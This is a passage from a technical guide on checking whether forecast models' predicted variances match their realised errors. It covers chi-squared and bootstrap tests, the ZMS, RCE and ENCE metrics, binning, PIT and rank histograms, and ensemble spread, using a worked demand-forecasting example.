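*It's TIME* (2026) warns that datasets from separate periods can still share information, because values in a time series depend on each other. This makes a test unfair if the training data come from after the test period, but using earlier values to predict later ones is ordinary forecasting.

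The strictest test records forecasts before the outcomes exist. *Impermanent* (2026), a live benchmark built on activity data from the software site GitHub, requires this of every model. *Zero-shot time-series foundation models against the Khepri v1.5 baselines* (2026), a study of the carbon intensity of Nordic electricity, runs its main test on hours after the models' release. However, those forecasts were made after the outcomes were known, so the test can't rule out that settings were chosen after seeing the results. The study also rules this out with a separate test that logs each 96-hour forecast while most of those hours are still ahead.

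### Outcomes measured with error

Sometimes a forecast concerns the true value of a quantity while the check relies on an imperfect measurement. Write the measurement as y + e, where y is the true value and e is the measurement error. If e averages zero and is independent of both y and the forecast m, then:

expected (y + e − m)² = expected (y − m)² + variance of e

The analyst should therefore subtract the measurement variance from the MSE before comparing it with the predicted variance. Suppose a temperature ensemble predicts a variance of 1.0, its MSE against thermometer readings is 1.5, and the readings have an error variance of 0.4. The corrected MSE is 1.1, so most of the apparent overconfidence came from thermometer error. *Additive Model Perturbations Scaled by Physical Tendencies for Use in Ensemble Prediction* (2023) mentions uncorrected observation error and forecast bias as reasons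 why its temperature errors may exceed the ensemble spread.

If the model forecasts the reading itself, the analyst adds the measurement variance to the predicted variance instead. This raises the ensemble's predicted variance to 1.4, which the analyst compares with the uncorrected 1.5. A model fitted to past readings normally includes the measurement variance in its noise estimate already, so adding it again would count it twice. To check such a model's forecasts of the true value, the analyst has to subtract the measurement variance from both the predicted variance and the realised squared error.

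Dirkson and Buehner state that the correction requires unbiased observations whose errors are independent of the forecasts and of the truth. Sales records can break the first condition because they understate demand when a product sells out, so the figures are too low in the weeks when demand was highest. A thermometer with a constant offset can break the second condition if its readings also feed the forecast, because the offset then partly cancels and the forecast's errors look smaller than they are.

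### How many cases

Even a fair test gives an imprecise MSE if it contains few cases. For independent normal errors with mean zero and equal variance, the 95% confidence interval for the true MSE is:

| Errors | True MSE, relative to the observed MSE |
|---|---|
| 50 | 30% lower to 55% higher |
| 100 | 23% lower to 35% higher |
| 235 | 16% lower to 21% higher |
| 900 | 9% lower to 10% higher |

Archer, Snell and colleagues (2020), in *Minimum sample size for external validation of a clinical prediction model*, recommend at least 235 patients for testing any medical model that predicts a continuous outcome. They aim to estimate the residual variance to within 10%, but their formula takes a square root, so the 10% applies to the standard deviation. The margin for the variance is about 21%, and reducing it to 10% requires nearly four times as many patients. Both sample sizes need to be larger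 if the model occasionally makes very large errors.

A small test set can make a good model look bad. Riley, Snell and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 3)*, simulated 100 studies of 100 patients each, in which the model's predicted risks were correct by construction. Among patients with a predicted risk of 90%, the estimated share who deteriorated still ranged from about 60% to 100% across the studies.

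These numbers assume independent errors. Forecasts with overlapping horizons break that assumption. If a planner forecasts four weeks ahead every week, two successive forecasts have three weeks in common. Suppose that each error is the sum of four independent weekly shocks of equal variance. Errors one, two and three weeks apart then have correlations of 0.75, 0.5 and 0.25. For normal errors, the correlations between the squared errors are the squares of these, which add up to 0.875. The effective number of cases among 100 forecasts is:

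100 ÷ (1 + 2 × 0.875) ≈ 36

Using every fourth forecast would remove the overlap but leave only 25 cases, so it is better to keep all 100 and allow for the correlation. For forecasts 13 weeks ahead, the effective number of independent cases would be only about 12.

Shared shocks have a similar effect across series. If the errors of any two shops in the same week have a correlation of 0.5, perhaps because the weather affects them all, their squared errors have a correlation of 0.25. The 1,000 errors from 50 shops over 20 weeks are then equivalent to about 1,000 ÷ (1 + 49 × 0.25) = 75 independent ones. Adding more shops could never raise this number above 80, but adding more weeks could.

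Cross-validation makes the forecast errors dependent even when the cases are independent, because each observation helps to fit the models that forecast all the others. The usual standard error does not account for this. Sivula, Magnusson and colleagues (2020), in *Uncertainty in Bayesian Leave-One-Out Cross-Validation Based Model Comparison*, simulated 2,000 datasets for each of several settings and compared two regression models on each dataset. The usual standard error of the difference in predictive performance was often too small, mainly when the dataset was small or the models made similar predictions. A single extreme outlier could also bias the estimated difference.

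Sivula and colleagues simulated comparisons between models, but they cite earlier experiments in which the standard error for a single model was also much too small when data were scarce, the model was wrong or there were outliers. They add that when two models predict almost the same, the choice between them has little effect on accuracy. Underestimating the standard error matters more in a check of predicted variance, because a margin that is too narrow can make a chance difference look like a fault in the model.

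## Testing whether predicted and realised error match on average

An analyst who compares predicted and realised error needs a statistic that measures the mismatch and a test of whether chance could explain it.

### Two measures of the mismatch

The simplest statistic is the MSE divided by the average predicted variance. In the demand example it is 6.8 ÷ 4 = 1.7, and any value above 1 points to overconfidence. Pernot uses a variant, the relative calibration error (RCE), which compares square roots:

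RCE = (root mean predicted variance − RMSE) ÷ root mean predicted variance

The target RCE is 0, and a negative value means the model is overconfident. The demand model's RCE is (2 − 2.61) ÷ 2 = −0.30, so its typical error was 30% larger than predicted.

The alternative is to scale each error before averaging. A z-score is a realised error divided by its predicted standard deviation, and the mean squared z-score (ZMS) should be 1. In the calm weeks the squared z-scores average 2.2 ÷ 2 = 1.1, and in the busy weeks 11.4 ÷ 6 = 1.9. The ZMS over all 100 weeks is therefore 1.5.

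The two results differ because the ratio gives more weight to forecasts with a large predicted variance. Since each squared error equals v × z², the ratio can also be written as:

MSE ÷ average predicted variance = Σ vᵢzᵢ² ÷ Σ vᵢ

Busy weeks account for three quarters of the total predicted variance, so the ratio is 0.75 × 1.9 + 0.25 × 1.1 = 1.7. The ZMS is 1.5 because it weights every week equally. If the 1.9 applied to the calm weeks and the 1.1 to the busy weeks, the ratio would fall to 1.3 but the ZMS would not change.

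The ratio directly tests the model's estimate of its MSE, which suits a planner whose costs depend on the size of the errors in units of demand. The ZMS is more sensitive to forecasts with a very small predicted variance. Over 100 weeks, a single week with a predicted variance of 0.01 and an error of 1 unit would add 0.01 to the MSE and 1 to the ZMS.

The ZMS can also detect variances assigned to the wrong forecasts. The earlier model that swapped variances of 2 and 6 has a ratio of 1 but a ZMS of (2/6 + 6/2) ÷ 2 = 1.67.

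Overcautious and overconfident estimates can still cancel out in the ZMS. *Weaknesses of the ANEES and New Calibration Measures for Multivariate Predictions* (Walker, Reith-Braun and Hanebeck) gives the example of two temperature estimates with squared z-scores of 1/100 and 199/100. The average is exactly 1, although the first estimate was far too cautious and the second was overconfident.

They also show that excess variance can hide a bias. In their example, the true distribution has mean 0 and variance 1, while the forecast has mean 3 and variance 10. The expected squared error is 1 + 3² = 10, so the ZMS is 1 on average. The model estimates its expected squared error correctly, but its 95% interval contains 99.9% of outcomes if both distributions are normal.

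An analyst can find such a bias by splitting the ZMS into the variance of the z-scores and the square of their mean. In this example the variance is 0.1 and the squared mean is 0.9. *Prediction uncertainty validation for computational chemists* (Pernot, 2022) recommends correcting any systematic bias and then testing whether the variance of the z-scores is 1, because this test requires no assumption about the shape of the error distribution.

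### The chi-squared test

If the model is right and the errors are independent and normal, the z-scores are independent draws from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. The sum of n squared z-scores, or n times the ZMS, then follows a chi-squared distribution with n degrees of freedom. This distribution has mean n and variance 2n, so the ZMS has mean 1 and:

standard error of the ZMS = √(2/n)

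For 100 forecasts the standard error is 0.14, so the demand model's ZMS of 1.5 lies 3.5 standard errors above 1. A correct model would have a ZMS between 0.74 and 1.30 in 95% of tests, and a ZMS of 1.5 or more in only about one test in 1,100. That probability is somewhat higher than a normal approximation suggests, because the chi-squared distribution has a longer tail on the right.

Under the same assumptions, the standard error of the ratio is √(2 Σ vᵢ²) ÷ Σ vᵢ. In the example it is 0.16, slightly more than for the ZMS, because the busy weeks have most of the weight in the ratio. The ratio of 1.7 is 4.4 standard errors above 1.

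Engineers apply the same test to tracking systems. A Kalman filter estimates a moving object's position and velocity from noisy measurements and predicts how large its errors should be. The normalised estimation error squared (NEES) extends the squared z-score to several quantities with correlated errors, and its expected value is the number of quantities. According to *A Normal Variance Mixture Model for Robust Kalman Filtering* (2025), the sum of the NEES over N simulated runs with L quantities follows a chi-squared distribution with N × L degrees of freedom. *Kalman Filter Auto-tuning through Enforcing Chi-Squared Normalized Error Distributions with Bayesian Optimization* (2023) explains that engineers usually run this test in simulations because it requires the object's true position. An average below the acceptance range means that the filter overestimates its errors, and more runs make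 the range narrower.

When the true position is unknown, engineers can compute the normalised innovation squared (NIS), which compares each new measurement with the filter's forecast of it. This is closer to a test on held-out demand. NIS can be too low even when NEES is too high. In *5G ISAC-Based UAV Detection and 3-D Tracking Using Uplink Sounding Reference Signals* (2026), a simulated drone tracker had an average NEES of 23.29 against an expected 4, so its predicted variances were roughly six times too small. Its NIS, however, was below the expected 3. Changing the measurement noise assumed in the filter moves both statistics in the same direction, so that change alone could not fix the filter.

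### Heavy-tailed errors

The chi-squared test depends heavily on the errors being normal. For independent z-scores with variance 1 and any shape, the standard error of the ZMS is:

√((kurtosis − 1)/n)

For z-scores with a mean of zero, kurtosis is their average fourth power divided by the square of their average second power. It is 3 for a normal distribution and higher for distributions that produce more extreme values. A t-distribution with 5 degrees of freedom, scaled to variance 1, has a kurtosis of 9, which doubles the standard error for 100 forecasts to 0.28. The same ZMS of 1.5 is then only 1.8 standard errors above 1.

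In large samples, an analyst who ignored this and used the chi-squared test at the 5% level would reject a correct model about a third of the time. Tests that compare variances between groups of errors have the same weakness. *Three-group variance-ratio tests for heteroscedasticity in linear regression* (2026) simulated errors from a t-distribution with 3 degrees of freedom. At the 5% level, several standard tests wrongly rejected equal variances in 17% to 53% of cases, while an outlier-resistant test did so in 8% to 11%.

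With 3 degrees of freedom, even the corrected formula fails. A distribution's tail index describes how quickly extreme values become rarer, and a lower index means heavier tails. *Heavy Tails and Predictive Ability Testing* (2026) points out that squaring an error halves its tail index. For this t-distribution the index falls from 3 to 1.5, and any index below 2 means infinite variance, so the ZMS has no finite standard error, although its expected value is still 1. The paper develops tests and confidence intervals for averages that allow for infinite variance.

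The true kurtosis is also hard to estimate. It depends on the fourth powers of the errors, so one or two extreme errors among 100 can determine the estimate.

### The bootstrap

The bootstrap resamples the observed errors, so the analyst does not have to choose an error distribution. The analyst draws 100 weeks at random from the 100 held-out weeks, with replacement, so some weeks can repeat, and keeps each week's error with its predicted variance. The analyst then calculates the ZMS, repeats the process perhaps 10,000 times and finds the range that contains the middle 95% of the results. If the range excludes 1, the mismatch is significant at the 5% level. Pernot uses the BCa version, which adjusts the ends of the range for bias and skewness.

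If the demand errors were normal within each type of week, the bootstrap standard error would be about 0.22 and the range roughly 1.1 to 1.9. This standard error is larger than 0.14 because it reflects the realised errors, which were larger than the model predicted. If the errors had a kurtosis of 9 within each type of week, the standard error would be about 0.44 and the range would usually include 1.

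Resampling single weeks breaks up any dependence between neighbouring errors, which usually makes the range too narrow. A block bootstrap draws runs of consecutive weeks instead. For the overlapping four-week forecasts described earlier, the blocks should span more than three weeks. With blocks of eight weeks, 100 weeks contain only about 12 separate blocks, so the range is itself imprecise. If the data cover many shops, the analyst should keep all the shops together for each week drawn, to preserve the effect of shocks that affect many shops at once.

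The effective sample size, about 36 out of 100 for the four-week forecasts, gives a quick check on the result. With normal errors, the standard error of the ZMS is √(2/36) = 0.24, so a ZMS of 1.5 would be 2.1 standard errors above 1.

### Where the two statistics disagree

Pernot compared the RCE and the ZMS on nine published datasets of machine-learning predictions in chemistry and materials science, each with between 2,040 and 13,885 cases. The models' developers had already recalibrated the predicted uncertainties. Using bootstrap intervals, he reached different conclusions with the two statistics on five of the nine datasets. Four of the results show the pattern, with 95% intervals in brackets:

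| Dataset and model | RCE (target 0) | ZMS (target 1) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diffusion, random forest | 0.02 (−0.02 to 0.06) | 0.96 (0.87 to 1.11) | Passes both |
| Diffusion, Gaussian process | 0.10 (0.06 to 0.14) | 0.85 (0.78 to 0.93) | Fails both |
| Perovskites, linear model | 0.06 (−0.003 to 0.12) | 1.23 (1.16 to 1.30) | Passes RCE only |
| QM9 molecules, neural network | −0.26 (−0.68 to −0.001) | 0.97 (0.94 to 1.01) | Passes ZMS only |

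For the perovskites, the ZMS indicates overconfidence, while the RCE suggests slight underconfidence. A few very large predicted variances can raise the average predicted variance enough to hide overconfidence elsewhere. They have little effect on the ZMS, because dividing by a large standard deviation usually gives a small z-score.

Pernot tested this explanation by removing the cases with the largest predicted variances, up to 10% of each dataset. The ZMS always stayed within its original interval, but the RCE moved outside its interval in three datasets. After he removed the top 5%, the two statistics agreed better on those three. He attributed the other two disagreements mainly to heavy-tailed errors, which can affect both statistics.

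He then generated artificial datasets of 5,000 cases in which the predicted variances were correct, so a 95% interval should have included the target 95% of the time. With normal errors, the ZMS intervals did so even when the predicted variances had very heavy tails. The RCE intervals included the target less than 80% of the time in the most extreme case. Very heavy tails also biased the RCE itself. The plain ratio, which compares variances instead of their square roots, did not have this bias but still had large scatter.

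Heavy-tailed errors made both statistics less reliable. The bootstrap intervals became unreliable when the errors followed a t-distribution with fewer than 6 degrees of freedom, and at 2.1 degrees they included the target only about 65% of the time. The intervals are too narrow because a sample often misses the rarest and largest errors, and resampling cannot restore them. The demand example has 5 degrees of freedom, so its bootstrap intervals would also need to be interpreted with caution, especially with only 100 forecasts.

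To identify such data, Pernot uses a skewness measure that is less sensitive to outliers:

(mean − median) ÷ mean absolute distance from the median

The skewness measure ranges from −1 to 1 and is 0 for a symmetric distribution. For the square of a normal variable, it is about 0.64. Pernot questions the RCE when the skewness exceeds 0.6 for the predicted variances or 0.8 for the squared errors, and the ZMS when it exceeds 0.8 for the squared z-scores. These limits are based on the kinds of distribution in his datasets and may differ for others.

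He later applied the comparison to 33 more datasets of material properties, and the statistics agreed on only 14. In 16 of the 33, the squared z-scores were too skewed for a reliable ZMS test. In a dataset of elastic properties, five extreme errors pushed the ZMS to about 820, yet the model passed because the bootstrap interval was very wide. The analyst should look at the statistic and the largest errors as well as whether the model passed.

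Pernot concludes that the ZMS is the better choice for data like these, though not a fully reliable one. *On the good reliability of an interval-based metric to validate prediction uncertainty* (Pernot, 2024) offers an alternative test based on coverage, the share of outcomes that fall within 1.96 predicted standard deviations of the forecast. Coverage is within half a percentage point of 95% for any t-distribution with variance 1 and more than 3 degrees of freedom. An extreme error counts as one miss, however large it is. Pernot could assess 23 of the 33 datasets with this test, and 18 passed. Coverage and the ZMS agreed on 13 of the 17 datasets where he could apply both tests.

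If the demand errors are normal within each type of week, about 89 of the 100 intervals would contain the outcome. A correct model would cover 89 or fewer about 1% of the time, so the evidence is weaker than from the chi-squared test, though it depends less on the tails. But coverage does not measure the size of the misses, which matters to a planner concerned about rare but very large shortages.

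### Simulating whole held-out sets

A Bayesian model can also supply its own reference distribution for the MSE:

1. Take one posterior draw and keep it for all 100 held-out weeks.
2. Simulate demand in every week, including noise.
3. Average the squared distances between the simulated outcomes and the model's original forecasts.
4. Repeat this for thousands of draws and find the share of simulated MSEs that are at least as large as the realised 6.8.

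This share is a p-value, and a very small one suggests that the model is overconfident. In *Holdout Predictive Checks for Bayesian Model Criticism*, Moran, Blei and Ranganath (2019) prove that, under standard conditions, such p-values have the right distribution in large samples for a class of statistics. They also show why the outcomes must be new, using a regression with 50 observations and 100 coefficients that overfitted because its coefficients were only weakly restricted. The check correctly rejected this model on held-out data, but not on the data used to fit it.

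Keeping one draw for the whole set matters because the real outcomes also share one set of true parameters. *Why Calibration Error is Wrong Given Model Uncertainty* (Gopal, 2021) illustrates this with a model in which an unknown mean θ has a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. Outcomes vary around θ with variance 1, so the model forecasts 0 with a predicted variance of 2. Suppose θ is actually 0.5. With enough outcomes, the MSE settles at 1 + 0.5² = 1.25 and the ratio settles at about 0.63. A test that treats the errors as independent would eventually reject the model, even though 0.5 is a plausible value under its distribution for θ.

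When large sets are simulated with one θ per set, 95% of the MSEs fall between 1.0 and 6.0, so an MSE of 1.25 is unremarkable. Gopal also considers the reverse case, in which the outcomes are really independent with mean 0 and variance 2. The MSE is then 2, which does not look suspicious even though the model is wrong. The variance of the outcomes around their own average would reveal the fault, because it is about 1 in every large simulated set and 2 in the real data.

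Shared parameters could change the conclusion about the demand model too. Suppose every busy week had the same four posterior draws as the week examined earlier. The simulated MSEs for busy weeks would be near 6, 3, 3 and 12, so the realised 11.4 would not be surprising. But the value near 12 comes from a draw whose mean demand is 3 units above the forecast. If this gap explains the large errors, demand in busy weeks should have exceeded the forecast by about 3 units on average, which the analyst can check.

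The simulation must also make forecasts the same way the model does. If the model updates its posterior every week, each simulated history needs the same updates, which can take a lot of computation. But updating makes the shared parameters less of a problem for one-week-ahead forecasts. If the model is correct, the squared z-scores of these forecasts are uncorrelated, because each forecast already accounts for the earlier outcomes.

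The reference distribution also depends on the error distribution assumed in the simulation. In *Validation of ML-UQ calibration statistics using simulated reference values*, Pernot (2024) simulated errors by multiplying each dataset's predicted standard deviations by random numbers with mean 0 and variance 1. The average simulated ZMS was 1 whatever distribution he used for the random numbers, but the range around it changed. For the QM9 molecules, the 95% range was 0.98 to 1.02 with normal errors and 0.96 to 1.04 with errors from a t-distribution with 6 degrees of freedom. The observed ZMS was 0.97, so the model would fail the test if normal errors were assumed but pass if t-distributed errors were assumed.

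He therefore prefers bootstrap intervals for the ZMS, whose target is known. For a statistic without a known target, he recommends simulating the target under at least two error distributions and rejecting the statistic for this purpose if the results differ by more than the simulation error. A Bayesian model already specifies its noise distribution, so a poor result can mean that the distribution's tails are wrong even if its variance is right.

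### The log score

The log score is minus the logarithm of the probability density that the model gave to the outcome, so lower values are better. For normal forecasts, its average is:

½ × (ZMS + average of ln v + ln 2π)

Once the forecasts are fixed, the average log score depends on the outcomes only through the ZMS, so testing one is equivalent to testing the other. If the demand model's predictive distributions are normal, its expected average score is 2.04, but its actual average is 2.29. The difference of 0.25 is half the amount by which the ZMS exceeds 1.

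The ln v term matters when comparing models because increasing every predicted variance lowers the ZMS but raises this term, so a model can't keep improving its log score by predicting ever larger variances. The Dawid–Sebastiani score uses only the sum z² + ln v. *Machine Learning for Inverse Problems and Data Assimilation* (2024) explains that this score ranks normal forecasts the same way as the log score but can also assess other forecasts with a finite mean and variance.

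Knüppel, Krüger and Pohle (2022), in *Score-based calibration testing for multivariate forecast distributions*, propose a general test of whether realised and expected scores match on average. They calculate the difference between the two scores for every forecast and use a t-test to check whether its mean is zero, with standard errors that allow for changing variance and dependence over time. In one simulated example, a forecaster predicts two correlated quantities but gives them half their true variance, and the realised log score is worse than expected by 1 on average. When a model supplies only posterior samples, they recommend the energy score, which the analyst can calculate from distances between samples and outcomes. The test can therefore assess several weeks jointly, including the correlations that affect a season's total.

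### When the difference is not significant

With many forecasts, even a small mismatch can be statistically significant. One of the nine datasets in Pernot's comparison had 5,000 cases and a ZMS of 0.93, with an interval from 0.87 to 0.99. The model failed the test, but its predicted standard deviations were only about 4% too large.

With few forecasts, the test can miss a serious mismatch. Suppose the errors had been independent and normal, and the ZMS over 100 weeks had been 1.1. This is well inside the acceptance range of 0.74 to 1.30, but the 95% confidence interval for the true value runs from about 0.85 to 1.48, so the model might still be underestimating its squared error by about a third. If the true value were 1.3, the test would miss the mismatch about half the time.

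A non-significant result therefore means only that chance could explain the difference. To support a claim that the error estimate is accurate enough, the analyst should choose a tolerable range for the ZMS beforehand, perhaps 0.8 to 1.25, and require the whole confidence interval to lie inside it. If the ZMS is exactly 1 and the errors are independent and normal, about 175 forecasts would be enough. If the errors instead have a kurtosis of 9, the analyst would need about four times as many. Even then, the claim would apply only to the average over forecasts like those tested.

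## Testing whether they match for each kind of forecast

The demand model's ZMS of 1.5 averages 1.1 for calm weeks and 1.9 for busy ones. A planner who sets the reserve for a particular week needs to know whether the predicted variance is right for weeks of that kind. To check this, the analyst divides the held-out forecasts into groups and compares predicted and realised error in each.

### Comparing errors in bins

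Levi and colleagues group forecasts by their predicted variance:

1. Sort the held-out forecasts by predicted variance.
2. Divide them into bins of equal size, so that each bin contains forecasts with similar predicted variances.
3. In each bin, calculate the RMSE and the square root of the average predicted variance.
4. Plot the RMSE against this root mean variance, with one point for each bin.

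The plot is called a reliability diagram. Points on the diagonal show a match, and points above it show overconfidence. To summarise the diagram, Levi and colleagues average the relative gaps and call the result the expected normalised calibration error (ENCE):

ENCE = average over bins of |root mean variance − RMSE| ÷ root mean variance

The demand example has two bins:

| Weeks | Root mean variance | RMSE | Relative gap |
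|---|---|---|---|
| Calm | 1.41 | 1.48 | 0.05 |
| Busy | 2.45 | 3.38 | 0.38 |

The ENCE is the average of the two gaps, about 0.21. It doesn't show their direction, so a model whose error estimates were much larger than its real errors could have the same ENCE. The analyst should therefore look at the bins as well.

Each bin also needs its own confidence interval. If the 50 errors in each bin are independent and normal, the interval for the true variance ratio is about 0.77 to 1.71 in calm weeks and 1.33 to 2.95 in busy weeks. The model therefore underestimates its error in busy weeks, but its estimate for calm weeks may be correct.

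With many bins, a few will fail by chance. In *Calibration in Machine Learning Uncertainty Quantification*, Pernot (2023) calculates the ZMS in each bin with a 95% bootstrap interval, then counts the bins whose interval contains 1. If the intervals are reliable and the model is calibrated, about 95 of 100 bins should pass, though the number could vary by chance from about 90 to 99.

### Choosing the number of bins

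A perfect model does not have an ENCE of zero. Chance makes the RMSE in some bins too high and in others too low, and these gaps cannot cancel because the ENCE averages their absolute values. With k normal errors in a bin, the RMSE has a relative standard error of about 1/√(2k). The average absolute size of a normal deviation is √(2/π) times its standard deviation, so for a perfect model:

expected ENCE ≈ √(2/π) × 1/√(2k) = 1/√(πk)

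A perfect model would have an ENCE of 0.08 with two bins of 50 weeks, well below the demand model's 0.21. If the analyst used ten bins of 10 weeks, a perfect model's ENCE would be about 0.18.

For a fixed number of forecasts, the expected ENCE of a perfectly calibrated model therefore grows with the square root of the number of bins. Pernot (2023), in *Properties of the ENCE and other MAD-based calibration metrics*, confirmed this by simulation. With 5,000 forecasts in 36 bins, a perfectly calibrated model had an ENCE of 5%. He concludes that ENCE values are comparable only if they are computed with the same bins.

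Pernot's solution is to calculate the ENCE for several numbers of bins, plot it against the square root of that number, and extend a fitted straight line back to zero. For a calibrated model, the confidence interval of the intercept should include 0. He tried this on the QM9 molecules, for which the model's developers had reported an ENCE of about 5% with 15 bins. The intercept was 1.9%, which was significantly different from zero but meant that less than half of the reported error was real. *Stratification of uncertainties recalibrated by isotonic regression* (2023) advises leaving out the smallest numbers of bins, where the ENCE often departs from the straight line. In QM9, a few very large errors fell into a single bin and dominated the average when there were few bins.

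Smaller bins show more precisely where a fault lies, but their estimates are less reliable. Pernot recommends at least 100 forecasts per bin, which gives nominal 95% bootstrap intervals a true coverage of at least 90%. If the z-scores follow a heavy-tailed t-distribution, reaching 95% coverage takes about 1,000 forecasts per bin. Wibbeke, Rohjans and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Quality of the Quantified Uncertainty*, also suggest about 100, but call this an educated guess. At 100 per bin, the demand data are enough for only one bin, so the results for calm and busy weeks depend on the assumption of normal errors. Larger studies often use 10 to 15 bins, and *A systematic evaluation of uncertainty quantification techniques in deep learning* (2025) uses 15.

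Equal-sized bins cause a problem when many forecasts have the same predicted variance. If the analyst divided the 100 demand weeks into three bins, the middle one would contain about 17 calm weeks and 17 busy ones, and which weeks those were would depend on their order in the data file. Such ties are common after some kinds of recalibration. The 13,885 QM9 predictions have only 138 distinct uncertainties. Pernot suggests keeping tied forecasts together and merging small groups with their neighbours until each has at least 100 cases.

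### Grouping by input, horizon and period

A model's predicted variance can match its mean squared error (MSE) in every bin of predicted variance and still be wrong for identifiable kinds of cases. Suppose it predicts a variance of 6 for both holiday weeks and promotion weeks, but the true variance is 3 for holidays and 9 for promotions. If the two are equally common, the bin has an expected MSE of 6 and looks correct. Only checking holiday weeks and promotion weeks separately would show the fault.

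Pernot calls agreement at each level of predicted uncertainty "consistency" and agreement for each value of the inputs "adaptivity". He tested both on QM9, which passes the ZMS test over all molecules together. Of 100 bins, 86 passed when he sorted the molecules by predicted uncertainty, but only 60 passed when he sorted them by molecular mass. Most of the failures by mass were among molecules lighter than 120 daltons, where the ZMS was around 0.5, meaning that the predicted standard deviations were about 1.4 times too large. Sorting by predicted uncertainty could not have shown that the error was in the light molecules.

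If the inputs are images or text, Pernot suggests grouping by a simpler quantity derived from them, or by the forecast value itself. He also considered testing random groups of cases, but a random group is unlikely to isolate a local fault, and if it fails the test, there is no clue to the cause.

For time series, the analyst should also group forecasts by horizon and period, because errors in the predicted variance at different horizons can cancel in the same way. Comparing the earlier and later halves of the held-out period can show whether the error estimate has become less accurate over time.

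The groups must depend only on information available when the forecast was made. Suppose a model correctly forecasts a normal distribution with mean 12 and variance 6 every week. In the 10% of weeks with the highest demand, demand will exceed the forecast mean by 4.3 units on average, because the analyst has selected the weeks with large positive errors. Grouping by realised demand would therefore make a perfect model look badly biased.

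### Regression on the predicted variance

Regression avoids the choice of bins. The analyst fits a straight line to the individual forecasts:

squared error = a + b × predicted variance

For a calibrated model, the intercept a is 0 and the slope b is 1. If every predicted variance were half the true one, b would be 2 and a would still be 0. If the model left out a constant source of noise, b would be 1 and a would be positive. A slope between 0 and 1 means the predicted variances are too spread out.

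In the demand example, the line passes through the two group averages. The slope is (11.4 − 2.2) ÷ (6 − 2) = 2.3 and the intercept is −2.4. If the errors are normally distributed, the standard error of the slope is about 0.58, so the slope is significantly above 1. Squared errors scatter more when the variance is large, so the analyst needs standard errors that allow for this.

Regression can also test whether two groups differ. Regressing the squared z-scores on an indicator for busy weeks gives a mean of 1.1 for calm weeks and a difference of 0.8 for busy ones, with a standard error of about 0.44 on the difference. The data therefore show that the model is overconfident in busy weeks, but do not quite establish that it is more overconfident in busy weeks than in calm ones. It could still be underestimating the variance by the same factor in both, which matters if the planner wants to correct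 the two kinds of week separately.

A straight line can miss a curved relationship, such as predicted variances that are right at both ends of the range but too small in the middle. *Uncertain of uncertainties?*, a comparison of metrics on chemical data, combines the two approaches by fitting a line to the binned RMSE and root mean variance. In its tests, scaling the uncertainties to create a mismatch with the errors made both the slope and the intercept worse. The miscalibration area, which measures how far coverage departs from its target over all interval widths, did not detect the mismatch.

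### Why correlation is a poor test

Even a perfect ensemble need not show a high correlation between predicted and realised errors, because its spread predicts only the average error (Whitaker and Loughe, 1998, *The relationship between ensemble spread and ensemble mean skill*).

For a perfect model with normal errors, the correlation between the predicted standard deviation and the absolute error is:

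√(2/π) × standard deviation of the predictions ÷ standard deviation of the absolute errors

Here "predictions" means the predicted standard deviations. If these were all the same, the correlation would be uninformative. If they varied enormously, it would approach √(2/π), or about 0.80, the most a perfect model can achieve.

If the demand model were perfect, its correlation would be 0.798 × 0.518 ÷ 1.274 = 0.32. With the errors that actually occurred, assuming they are normally distributed within each type of week, the expected correlation is about 0.43. The overconfident model would thus have a higher correlation than the perfect one, because errors differ more between busy and calm weeks than it predicted. Multiplying all the predicted standard deviations by ten would not change the correlation.

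*Assessing the ensemble spread-error relationship* (2014) recommends comparing the correlation between spread and error with its theoretical limit instead of with 1. It also recommends checking whether the spread varies enough to justify running an ensemble. Levi and colleagues measure this variation by dividing the standard deviation of the predicted standard deviations by their mean. This ratio is 0.27 for the demand model. The ratio does not show whether the variation is correct, so they use it only alongside the ENCE.

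### Coverage and rank histograms

The checks so far test the variance, but a planner may need the whole predictive distribution. The analyst can start by checking coverage in each group. If errors were normal, the demand model's 95% intervals would contain 93.8% of outcomes in calm weeks and, as calculated earlier, 84.5% in busy ones. Its 50% intervals would contain 48% in calm weeks and 37.5% in busy ones. Checking coverage at several levels can reveal a distribution with the right variance but the wrong shape. Pernot considers intervals and full distributions the most promising basis for testing calibration when errors have heavy tails.

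The probability integral transform (PIT) distinguishes outcomes that were too high from those that were too low, which coverage of a central interval does not. It is the probability that the predictive distribution assigned to outcomes at or below the one that occurred. If the forecast for a busy week is normal with mean 12 and variance 6, and demand turns out to be 16, the PIT value is 0.95. With posterior samples, the analyst can estimate it as the share of simulated outcomes at or below 16.

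If the predictive distributions are correct, PIT values are spread evenly between 0 and 1, so their histogram is flat. A U shape suggests that the distributions are too narrow, a dome suggests that they are too wide, and a slope suggests that the forecasts are biased. For the busy weeks in the demand example, about 35% of values would fall below 0.1 or above 0.9, compared with 20% for a correct model. If nearly all of these were above 0.9, the main fault would be that the forecasts are too low.

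A rank histogram applies the same idea to a small ensemble. The analyst sorts the members from lowest to highest and records where the outcome falls among them. With 50 members there are 51 possible positions, each equally likely if the outcome behaves like another member. The analyst doesn't have to assume a shape for the distribution between or beyond the members.

Both histograms pool forecasts, so a flat result does not prove that the individual distributions are right. Levi and colleagues construct an example in which the outcome always follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. For each case, the forecaster draws an independent random number from the same distribution and uses its absolute value as the width of a Cauchy distribution, which is bell-shaped with very heavy tails. The outcome divided by this width follows a standard Cauchy distribution, as the ratio of two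 independent standard normal variables does. Coverage is therefore exactly right at every level and the PIT histogram is flat, even though the predicted uncertainty is random.

### How a wrong ensemble can pass

Dirkson and Buehner show why neither a match between spread and error nor a flat rank histogram is enough. They consider many ensemble forecasts for the same place and horizon, and use these quantities:

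- μₓ and μᵧ are the long-run means of an ensemble member and of the truth.
- σₓ² and σᵧ² are their climatological variances, which measure how much a member and the truth vary over the whole set of forecasts.
- Cₓₓ is the covariance between two members of the same ensemble.
- Cₓᵧ is the covariance between a member and the truth.

The variance within an ensemble is smaller than the climatological variance because its members tend to be high or low together. It equals half the expected squared difference between two members:

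expected ensemble variance = σₓ² − Cₓₓ

In a large ensemble, the members' individual deviations average out, and the variance of the ensemble mean over all the forecasts is Cₓₓ. The squared error of the ensemble mean is therefore, on average:

expected MSE = (μₓ − μᵧ)² + Cₓₓ + σᵧ² − 2Cₓᵧ

Subtracting the second formula from the first gives:

expected gap = −(μₓ − μᵧ)² + (σₓ² − σᵧ²) − 2(Cₓₓ − Cₓᵧ)

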